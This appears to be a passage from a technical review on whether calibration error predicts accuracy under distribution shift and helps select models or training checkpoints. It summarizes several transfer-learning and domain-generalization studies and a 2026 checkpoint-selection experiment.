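The largest study of what predicts accuracy in new environments found little support for calibration. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and evaluated them on 172 pairs of familiar and new datasets. Calibration on familiar data did not predict accuracy on new data. Accuracy on familiar data was the best predictor available from a single dataset, and accuracy on other held-out domains was better still. Calibration also carried over to new data less well than any other measure they tested.

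Better calibration over several domains went with higher accuracy in a new domain on Office-Home, but with lower accuracy on DomainNet. A separate measure of invariance, based on groups inferred from the data, predicted calibration on new data but not accuracy. This fits the theory reasonably well, since invariance guarantees that a score means the same thing across domains, and a classifier with meaningful scores can still be inaccurate.

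However, Wenzel and colleagues did not test Wald and colleagues' rule, because they fine-tuned each network on one dataset and did not recalibrate the candidates before comparing them. Their ECE therefore includes the shared overconfidence that recalibration would remove.

Other studies do find that calibration and accuracy improve together. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters. Models that were larger or had more pretraining data had lower error and lower ECE in new domains. The researchers suggest that better calibration helps explain the gain in accuracy through invariant features. But size and pretraining data could improve accuracy and calibration independently. The researchers also measured ECE in the test domain, where a user choosing a model has no labels,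 and they warn that a model that has learned nothing can have a low ECE.

Calibration and accuracy have other causes in common. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that random noise in a model's predictions raises both calibration error and classification error, so we should expect some correlation. Overfitting may be another shared cause. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that networks are typically calibrated on their training data, and that calibration worsens on test data by no more than accuracy does. A network that overfits less will therefore tend to be better calibrated, whether or not it uses spurious features.

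The choice of models can reverse a finding. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, used models similar to those in earlier work, it reproduced the result that adversarial training improves calibration, but it found the opposite across a broader collection. Calibration rankings also seem sensitive to the amount of training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, compared rankings after training on 1% and 75% of the data. The rank correlation was 0.75 for accuracy and only 0.28 for calibration.

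When unlabelled data from the new environment are available, agreement between models may predict accuracy better than calibration does. The original theory of this method requires the models to be calibrated as a group. However, *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked models by accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.979, on one dataset where calibration was poor, RxRx1.

### A test of the selection rule in 2026

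A correlation between ECE and accuracy across models does not show that lowering ECE raises accuracy. Temperature scaling is a counterexample, since it can lower ECE without changing any predicted class. ECE is still useful for model selection if the models with the lowest ECE turn out to be more accurate.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested this on checkpoints, which are versions of the same network saved at different stages of training. They ran five training methods on three image benchmarks, 540 runs in all, and saved 51 checkpoints per run. Their rule keeps the checkpoints whose accuracy in the training domains is within half a percentage point of the best, then ranks them by a combination of cross-entropy and calibration error for each class. Unlike Wald and colleagues, they do not recalibrate first.

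Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS and evaluated it on the 360 runs from the other two benchmarks. Compared with choosing the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, it raised average accuracy in the new domain by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.50. Calibration in the new domain also improved slightly, and the evidence for that gain was stronger. But the calibration gain may have come from reducing errors that recalibration would fix anyway. In a separate test, they fitted a temperature to each selected checkpoint, after which the two rules had practically the same ECE.

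On PACS, they also tried ranking by ECE alone, which is closer to the original proposal:

| Choice among checkpoints within half a point of the best | Accuracy in the new domain (%) |
|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | 80.7 |
| Cross-entropy and calibration combined | 80.6 |
| Average over all eligible checkpoints | 80.4 |
| Lowest ECE | 80.2 |

The differences are small, but ECE showed no sign of being useful here. It did far worse without the accuracy requirement. On Office-Home, the untrained starting network had the lowest ECE in 94.4% of runs, and average accuracy in the new domain was 2.6%.

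These results do not rule out gains like those on Colored MNIST, where a network that uses only the digit is about ten points less accurate in training than one that uses the colour. A tolerance of half a point would exclude the digit-only network. Giving up more training accuracy than that makes sense only if the new environment breaks a correlation that held in training. On Rotated MNIST, PACS and VLCS, Yoshida and Naganuma found that training and test accuracy rose together.

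Liu and colleagues prove that no rule based only on training environments can always choose the better checkpoint. If two checkpoints disagree about an input, the first could be right in one new environment containing only that input, and the second could be right in another. The training data are identical in both cases, so any selection rule has to rely on an assumption about how environments differ.
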